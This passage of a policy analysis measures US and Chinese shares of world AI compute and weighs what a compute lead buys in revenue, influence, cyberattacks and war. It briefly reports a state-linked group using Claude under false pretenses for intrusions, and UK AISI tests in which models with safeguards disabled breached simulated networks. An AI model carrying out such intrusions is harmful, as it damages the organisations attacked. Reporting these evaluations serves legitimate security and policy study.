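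More recent figures make pooling look even more effective if they include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Beijing can't take over a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk put all the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100e. Two-thirds of that is 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using. Two-thirds of the chips inside China would be 1.2 million H100e, about the same as Anthropic had.

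A Chinese national project's compute advantage wouldn't have lasted long. Forecasts reported by Epoch AI imply that OpenAI's compute will grow about fourfold in 2026, to roughly 7 million H100e, more than twice all the compute available to China a year earlier. American compute is also becoming more concentrated without any government plan. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue that simply, but even half of that increase would make a Chinese national project much less competitive.

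Pooling China's compute in a single project would also have drawbacks. The country's Nvidia and Huawei chips don't work together easily, and many are already in use serving customers. A single project would also give up the variety that Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees as China's strength. He contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. DeepSeek was almost unknown before its success in early 2025, so a planner choosing one national champion in 2023 would probably have picked another company.

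### Customers and influence

The clearest return on American compute so far may be revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $9 billion a year at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and at $30 billion by the end of March. Z.ai took in $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. Z.ai's model was only about six months behind in June, but Anthropic's annualized sales at the start of the year were already more than 80 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. This comparison overstates the gap between the two industries, because Chinese prices are lower and Z.ai isn't China's largest AI company. Still, a company whose model is slightly behind can earn far less, because businesses will pay extra for the best model and a company needs chips to serve them.

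Influence follows compute less closely. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes how American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run Chinese open models on American chips for customers around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China couldn't meet this demand itself because it doesn't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies.

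The usual rules assign compute to a country by its host, owner, user or chip supplier, and none of them accounts for who developed the model running on it. If an American company runs DeepSeek's model in Virginia on its own Nvidia chips, every rule counts that compute as American, even though the model is Chinese and its developer decided how it answers. A country could therefore raise its share of world compute while losing users to a rival's models, and the extra data centres would help those models spread.

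The export rule of November 2026 doesn't stop this either, because these providers are American or European firms that have already downloaded the weights. The US government could order American clouds to stop offering Chinese models, but customers could run the same weights elsewhere.

Bresnick argues that wider use of Chinese models brings China soft power and revenue. The revenue claim is weaker for open models, since a provider can often run them without paying the developer. American firms, meanwhile, profit from the chips. The soft power claim is plausible but hard to test. Nobody has shown, for example, that a Brazilian company's use of DeepSeek for customer service changes Brazil's policy towards China.

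### Intelligence, hacking and war

More compute lets militaries and intelligence agencies do more of some kinds of work. An agency needs about twice as much computing to transcribe and translate twice as many intercepted calls in the same time. Israel's army reached such a limit after it invaded Gaza in October 2023. Its internal servers became overloaded as large numbers of soldiers joined the system, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024. The commander of the army's computing unit said that it turned to commercial cloud companies, and that their storage and AI services made operations much more effective. Much of this was ordinary computing, so the case is better evidence of the value of cloud services than of AI chips. Israel got these services from American companies without having a large share of the world's compute.

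Other tasks need only access to a capable model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers used an American model under false pretenses, so they didn't need Chinese chips or a Chinese model.

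An AI-run cyberattack can cost little. In a December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, both OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for chips in Japan would pay for about seven million attacks at that price. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

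For a single target, then, a country with nine times as much compute has almost no advantage over one with an equally good model. Model quality matters much more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never succeeded on the same network. Compute affects the result indirectly, by helping a developer build the better model first.

A country with a weaker model can sometimes make up for it with more attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a smaller simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model in seven of ten. At those rates, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90% chance of success, but only two with the American model. One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate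 of the rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. Still, the gap means that the country with fewer chips would need more of them for each successful attack. This would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once, or to search all of its own software for flaws before an enemy found them.

Evidence from the battlefield is much weaker. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who told Congress that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. The article doesn't identify the weapons or the models. Even if Mahmood is right, a guidance system has to run on a small chip inside the weapon, so the attack would reveal very little about China's data centres.

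To measure a compute lead's value in war, researchers would need to know which jobs an army delayed or abandoned for lack of chips, and whether its opponent could run them. Armed forces rarely publish such records. The Israeli case comes close to providing one for a single army, but that army, whose servers were overloaded, already had far more computing power than its enemy.

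## Building a measure that could warn of one state pulling ahead

No single compute share would detect every way a state could pull ahead. A Chinese developer can rent more chips in Malaysia without changing any host share, and one American company can gather most of its country's compute without changing the American share. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that no single metric can capture the competition between the United States and China, and compares the two countries on seven dimensions, from hardware to finance. Five series could be enough for a measure limited to compute. No organisation publishes them as a set, so the table illustrates what existing data could support.

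| Series | Question | Main evidence | Possible updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host share | Which governments could inspect the chips or shut them down? | Customs records, site inventories | Quarterly |
| Owner share | Which governments could give orders to the owners? | Company accounts | Quarterly |
| User share | Whose developers can train and run the most AI? | Leases, developers' disclosures | Yearly |
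| Share of new supply | Which countries' shares are about to rise? | Chip sales, customs records | Quarterly |
| Largest project's share | How much compute can one developer put behind one goal? | Power capacity, leases | Yearly, and after any very large deal |

Quarterly updates look realistic for three of the series. Epoch AI revised its chip import data on 12 November 2026 and its chip sales data on 24 November. User shares are harder to update because they depend on occasional disclosures and press reports. Epoch AI has estimates of them for only five developers, all American.

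The newest evidence on host shares comes from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining each processor to its memory, so trade data can show where most of them go next. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Counting chips instead of compute would nearly double China's share, to about 18%, because many of its chips are slower models.

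A country's share of new supply should be based on the chips it receives, not the chips its companies design. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast in which the United States produces 43 to 111 times as much AI compute as Huawei in 2026, but China also buys foreign chips, legally and illegally, so the gap in chips received is far smaller.

### An illustrative reading for the end of 2026

Calculating a state's share requires a world total. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 66 million at the end of 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions grew at that rate from roughly 13 million H100e in 2025,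 the total would be 53 million at the end of 2026. Nvidia's expected output implies about 58 million.

| Series | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Host share | 74% (66–81%) | 8% (5–12%) |
| Owner share | 84% (77–91%) | 8% (5–12%) |
| User share | 75% (65–84%) | 10% (6–16%) |
| Share of 2026 additions | 78% (70–85%) | 6% (3–11%) |
| Largest project's share | 12% (8–17%) | Unknown; about 5% if China pooled its chips |

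The ranges are rough judgements, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. They don't come from a simulation.

The American host share starts from the 72% in the customs data and assumes that the United States kept getting 78% of new compute in the second half of the year. For China, the customs data give 10%, but adding up its chips gives 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 7% of 58 million. That total has four parts: ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, 0.9 million from Huawei, perhaps 1 million smuggled and 0.3 million from other sources. The table uses 8% for both China's host share and its owner share, since Chinese companies own most of the chips in China and few are known to own many abroad. Rented chips add about 2 percentage points to China's user share. The American user share is the weakest figure in the table because nobody has counted how much American-owned compute serves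 foreign customers.

OpenAI's forecast compute of 7 million H100e would be 12% of the world total. Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 2.5%, so counting by site would greatly understate how much compute one developer can direct. No comparable estimate exists for a Chinese developer. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that Beijing put two-thirds of the chips inside China into one project.

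The measure also needs rules for ambiguous cases. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. These chips equal about 1% of world compute. If Hong Kong counts as part of China and stored chips count as compute, China's host share rises from 8% to 9%, and the compute gap falls from 9.3:1 to 8.2:1. Analysts should set such rules before they see how each choice changes the result.

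### When a change is larger than the error

Suppose the next reading puts the American host share at 79%. Whether the 5-point rise is real depends on how far the errors in the two readings are related. If each reading could be wrong by $w$ in either direction, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the smallest change that stands out from the error is

$$w\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For the American host share, $w$ is about 7.5 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, a change must exceed 10.6 points to be distinguishable from estimation error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to 4.7 points, and the rise to 79% would just exceed it.

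Errors in successive readings tend to be correlated when analysts use the same method each time. If they underestimate the price of Google's chips in both years, both totals are too high, and much of the error cancels out when they calculate the change. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but analysts could estimate it from how past corrections affected successive readings.

The same calculation works for the compute gap if it uses logarithms. If the gap by host is about 9 to 1, with a range of 6 to 15, it would have to grow by about a third, to 12 to 1, for the change to be detectable when errors have a correlation of 0.8, and nearly double when they are unrelated. Rhodium Group expects strict export enforcement to double the gap in 2027, which would be detectable in either case.

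These thresholds fail if analysts change their method without recalculating the earlier reading. Epoch AI's correction for Amazon's Trainium2 would then have looked like a sudden loss of 700,000 American H100e. Site inventories have a similar problem when their coverage changes. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's list covered roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026 and 44% by September. If the July sites were 85% American and the newly listed ones 65%, the American share of the list would have dropped to 77% in two months without any chips moving.

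The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese clusters as lower-bound estimates. These estimates rise whenever researchers find another site, even one that opened years ago, so better research can look like growth in China's compute.

Frequent readings also produce false alarms by chance. Three quarterly series and two yearly ones give 14 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a rise that isn't real, they will produce 0.7 false alarms a year on average. Waiting for a second quarter to confirm each rise would remove many of these, but at Emberson's growth rate the world's stock of AI compute grows by about a third in that time.

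Missed warnings are harder to prevent. The American share could stay at 74% while one company's share of world compute rose from 12% to 40%, so the largest project needs its own series. A Chinese national project could use chips already in the country without changing any national share. None of the five series would show better training methods, such as those that may have helped Anthropic double its pace.

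### Whether any threshold can be justified

Any threshold for a state's share of AI compute is hard to defend. The United States already has more than half of the world's AI compute, a share that was the historical standard for naval leadership. No state has yet turned a lead in AI compute into dominance, so no past cases show at what share the danger begins.

Published ratios also fall on both sides of most thresholds a government might choose. In November 2026, Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from the Hoover Institution, put the American lead at roughly 7 to 1. Parrack had put it at 9 to 1 two weeks earlier, and Pilz and Khan project 11 to 1 when compute is counted by host country. An alarm set at 10 to 1 would go off only if the government used Pilz and Khan's figure.

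Thresholds for new supply would react faster, but that supply could swing widely. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and there was no smuggling. If it instead approved exports of the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia chip meant for China, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. An eightfold change from one licensing decision matters, but the next decision could reverse it.

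It makes more sense to choose a threshold for a particular response. If a needless response costs $C_f$ and failing to respond to a real breakaway costs $C_m$, responding is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the alarm is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

That probability may be low even for a good measure. Suppose one state starts to break away once every ten years and the measure detects 80% of such cases. It would give 0.08 true alarms a year alongside the 0.7 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. A response to an alarm is then worthwhile if failing to act when the alarm is real would do more than nine times as much harm as acting on a false one. Asking companies for more data easily meets that condition, but sabotaging a rival's data centre almost certainly doesn't, because a mistake could start a war.

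If the compute gap grew by a third within a year, with the earlier figure recalculated by the same method as the later one, that could justify an inquiry, but it wouldn't show that hegemony was near.

### Counting allies together

In the illustrative reading, countries other than the United States and China host 18% of world compute. If American allies host 12 of those 18 percentage points, adding them to the American share raises the lead over China only from 9.3 to 1 to 10.8 to 1. How allies are counted matters much more for judging whether other countries could balance the United States. With its allies, the United States would have about six times as much compute as everyone else combined, but if they sided with the rest of the world, it would have less than three times as much.

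Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a loose coalition of democracies that would build and govern AI together. They acknowledge that allied governments understandably doubt American reliability, and that a country without its own compute could lose access during a crisis. Many allies have little compute of their own. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

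Hosting chips doesn't protect an ally from being cut off. American companies own 84% of world compute in the reading, but the United States hosts only 74%, so these companies must own at least 10 of the 26 percentage points abroad. Very little of that is likely to be in China. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving customers abroad, other countries might be left with about 8% of world compute. If it also stopped the sale of new chips, their share would shrink to 2.4% within a year at the current growth rate.

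Allies can also withhold what they supply. JPMorganChase lists Taiwan as the leader in advanced chipmaking, the Netherlands in lithography (the machines that print circuits onto chips) and Japan in silicon wafers, while South Korea is a leader in memory. A halt in Taiwanese chipmaking would stop most new AI chips almost at once, but a Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take years to have its full effect because existing factories could keep running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of world compute would give a country or bloc leverage if it could credibly take that compute offline, much as oil exporters can cut supply.

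Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that a country's place in the AI supply chain can look very different depending on whether positions are counted by company headquarters or by territory. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements. Switzerland has nine recorded positions by headquarters but only one by territory, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

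An accurate series would give two totals for an alliance: the compute its members could use while they cooperate, and the compute each could keep using after a quarrel. Estimating the second total requires legal and political judgements as well as chip counts. Location also matters, because an alliance can lose compute it hosts to an attack even if no member withdraws. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

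### Proposals for better data

Identifying cloud customers would improve the user share most. A rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 would require American cloud companies to identify their customers and report foreign ones who train large AI models. In 2026, ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to put the rule into effect, and suggested that policymakers also work out how to protect customers' privacy. Congress was considering tighter rules on remote access in May, according to JPMorganChase. The export rule of November 2026 addresses some of the same issues for data centres abroad. A customer could evade identification by using a shell company or a reseller, or by renting from a provider outside American jurisdiction.

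Mandatory reporting of large clusters would improve estimates of the host and owner shares. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and computing power of clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. The order didn't specify the numerical precision of the operations, so its threshold was about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. A cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger site (81,000 H100e) would be above the 8-bit threshold but below the 16-bit one. An owner could also avoid reporting by splitting its chips among several sites, unless the rule counted linked sites together, as the November export rule does.

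Location verification would check where exported chips went after the sale. In one version, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

$$\text{greatest possible distance} = 200 \text{ km/ms} \times \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Relaying the message can only add delay, so a smuggler would have to extract the key or keep the chip offline. A chip that stopped replying would attract suspicion, though it might just be switched off. The method would reveal a chip's location but not who was using it, and it wouldn't cover Huawei's chips or older ones without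 the feature. JPMorganChase lists mandatory location tracking among the measures Congress was considering in May 2026.

Satellite monitoring needs no cooperation from the observed country, and international law doesn't forbid it, although governments can restrict what their own satellite companies sell. The Federation of American Scientists suggests it as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15 to $300, photographing 86 sites of 5 square kilometres each once a quarter would cost between $26,000 and $516,000 a year, so money isn't much of an obstacle. But the images don't show chips, and an owner could hide a smaller cluster in an existing city building.

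An international register would have governments declare their large clusters to a common body, which could compare the declarations with sales, customs records and satellite images. No treaty requires one for AI compute. The comparison could reveal missing sites. Suppose a government declares 60 sites and analysts, working separately, find 40, of which 30 are on both lists. The analysts found half of the declared sites, so if they found half of all sites, the true total is

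$$\frac{60 \times 40}{30} = 80$$

and the government has left out 20. The true number would be higher if some sites were hard for analysts to see and the government also left them off its list.

Comparing records from two governments can also help, but only if both publish them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade data in this way.

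The United Nations has kept a voluntary register of major arms transfers since the early 1990s, but China stopped reporting to it for about a decade in protest at American entries on sales to Taiwan. An AI register would have to deal with Taiwan from the start, since most advanced chips come from there. JPMorganChase notes that neither the United States nor China has an incentive to disclose its progress or its constraints. The two governments could raise the idea of a register in the official AI dialogue that China announced in May 2026.

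### Whether publishing shares would feed an arms race

Publishing national shares of AI compute could encourage governments to treat them as scores. CSIS already describes widening the absolute compute gap as an aim of American policy. A government judged by its share has a reason to buy chips it can't use well, and Chinese cities have built computing centres that stand partly empty. A government could also raise its share by changing what it counts. A state that sees itself falling behind might attack its rival's data centres while it still can.

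Publishing each estimate could also make the next one less reliable, because the sources it cites may then disappear. Some Chinese websites lost their content after earlier public reports cited them.

The main reply is that governments and the public will compare countries anyway, often with worse numbers. Voronoi, a data graphics website, repeated the totals from the ranking that counted planned sites. Someone who believed those totals would worry about the United Arab Emirates and dismiss China.

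Good figures can also support restraint. Parrack uses the 9 to 1 lead to argue that the United States has room to slow frontier AI development. American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that a slowdown is possible but calls for making sure that China holds back too. The lead does give some room. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the growth in its official figures, and the United States added no chips, China would need 29 months to close a 9 to 1 gap and 23 months to close a 6 to 1 gap, the bottom of the illustrative range.

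The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s offers some support for both sides. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The correction removed an exaggerated fear in Washington, but the United States still built a large missile force. When an American official publicly announced the country's superiority that October, the Soviet leadership learned that its bluff had failed. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.
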